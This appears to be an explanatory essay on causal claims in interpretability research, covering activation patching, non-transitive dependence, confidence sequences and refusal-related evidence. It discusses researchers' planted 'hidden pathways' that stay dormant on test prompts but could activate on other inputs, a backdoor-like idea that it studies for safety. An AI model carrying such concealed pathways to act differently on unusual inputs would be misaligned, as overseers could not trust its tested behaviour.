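Self-repair is more like a case where Suzy's rock hits the target first, and Billy's would have hit it if hers had missed. Researchers can find such a backup by ablating the main component and then searching again. When the causes act at the same time, researchers have no such clue about which ones to remove together. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

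Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ both start at 0, raising $a_1$ to 9 raises $b$ to 9, which reveals the full influence of $a_1$. If the two neurons are always active together, this may again require an unnatural state. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous causes of this kind in a large language model. The effects of components in these models usually add up, so each component makes at least some measurable difference.

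### Dependence that isn't transitive

Another of Mueller's examples is a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

In the original small network, too, $h_2$ depends on $h_1$ and the output depends on $h_2$, but changing $h_1$ leaves the output at 7 because $h_1$'s two contributions cancel.

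The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has given conditions that rule this out. If A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C as long as every route from A to C passes through B, and A can produce every value of B. In the small network, $h_1$ also has a route that bypasses $h_2$. The other condition fails in this example, where $a$ can only be 0 or 1:

$$b = a \qquad c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b \geq 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

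Changing $a$ changes $b$, and patching $b$ to 2 changes $c$, but changing $a$ never changes $c$. In an unedited run, $b$ never equals 2. A diagram whose arrows were tested separately can therefore show a chain of influence that the unedited network doesn't have. Mueller expects the conditions to fail often for individual neurons and attention heads, because information can take many routes around them.

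Keeping only the components that affect the final output creates the opposite problem, because it can leave out steps in the computation. Marks and colleagues mapped the features that lead a small model, Pythia 70M, to continue a numbered list with "4". Their map included a feature for counting upwards but nothing that produced it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing numbers.

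### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which kind of causal question their evidence can answer. For refusal, they distinguish:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: an activation predicts refusal | A classifier can detect refusal at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activation changes how often the model refuses | This edit changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards |
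| Counterfactual: a particular change would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it answered | The change would have worked in that forward pass | The change would work on other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half were judged to allow a stronger reading than the evidence supported. One common pattern was describing a patching result with the word "encodes" or the phrase "the circuit". The study acknowledges that such wording may just be a convention in the field, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

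They also warn against treating a sufficient cause as a necessary one. If patching a set of components produces a behaviour, other sets might produce it too. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions helps, but self-repair can make a component look unnecessary even when it produces the behaviour in ordinary runs.

The problem of hidden pathways remains when we move from interventions to counterfactuals. When a patch succeeds through one of Liu and Chen's planted pathways, it changes the answer on the tested prompts, and would have changed the answer to a particular prompt. Neither fact shows how the unedited model chooses its answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence before concluding that a model represents the concept a steering vector targets. The vector should keep working on different kinds of text, have specific effects, and combine with other edits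 as the proposed mechanism predicts.

### Certifying the average effect

Statistical certification addresses a different risk, that a result depends on which tests the researcher ran or when they stopped. The earlier figure of 738 tests for a margin of 0.05 applies only if the researcher sets the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the average repeatedly and stops when it looks good will overstate the result more than the stated 5% of the time.

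Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the results. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all possible stopping points:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2} \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, and $b_n$ is the margin after $n$ tests. At 95% confidence, the margin after 738 tests is about 0.11, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,200 tests.

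Another version, which needs fewer tests when the results vary little, works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one coin and bets against a proposed value for the average. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever having 20 coins. The researcher can therefore reject any value against which the gambler reaches 20. For a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, patches recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average. The betting method took 102 tests to certify that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler method took 1,875.

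The certificate covers only the edits the researcher specified. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each test swapped some activations between two images and compared the simplified network's answer with the original's. When each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, their answers matched 98.4% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they matched only 55.9% of the time. Both figures are correct, but statistics can't determine which edits are relevant to the unedited network.

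Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating an effect and identifying a causal structure. The method would also certify patches through a planted pathway if they recovered 97% of some behaviour.

### Unnatural responses as causal facts

Wu and colleagues don't think patches through dormant pathways are illusions. They call them "simply facts about how networks work". Interventionism supports this view because it doesn't require that the value a manipulation produces ever occur without the manipulation. In the copying network, setting $u_2$ to 2 raises the output by 4. Similarly, someone who holds a lighter under a fire sprinkler learns that heat makes it spray water, even if the building has never had a fire. The possibility constraint doesn't exclude such edits either, since a hook can produce the value.

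This defence works for claims about what a network's later steps would do with a given value. Setting $h_2$ to 9 shows that $y$ depends on $h_2$ and that $h_1$ doesn't depend on $h_2$, even if the network never reaches that state by itself. Back-patching shows what lower layers can do with a vector from a higher layer. The defence also works for claims about control. If a steering vector makes a model refuse dangerous requests, that claim is true whichever pathway produces the refusal, although the effect may change in an untested context.

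Hidden pathways can matter for safety too, because a pathway that is dormant on some inputs may be active on others. Liu and Chen made sure that their pathways were inactive on the test prompts, but other text might activate them. An edit that exposes such a pathway may reveal something the network could do on an unusual input, though the researcher still has to show that some input can trigger the pathway.

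The defence doesn't justify claims about how the network produces its ordinary outputs. Grant and colleagues distinguish between finding "a" pathway that does something and finding "the" pathway that does it. The patch to the copying network shows that the output can respond to $u_2$, but not that $u_2$ carries the input in unedited runs. Ablating $u_2$ in an otherwise unedited run doesn't change the output, while ablating $u_3$ lowers it to 0.

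In the small network with the extra neuron, a researcher who saw the output rise to 23 could check which later steps produced the rise and whether those steps are ever active in unedited runs. The extra neuron is always 0 in those runs. If the researcher holds it at 0 and again sets $h_2$ to 9, the output is 3, which correctly shows that $h_2$ lowers the output.
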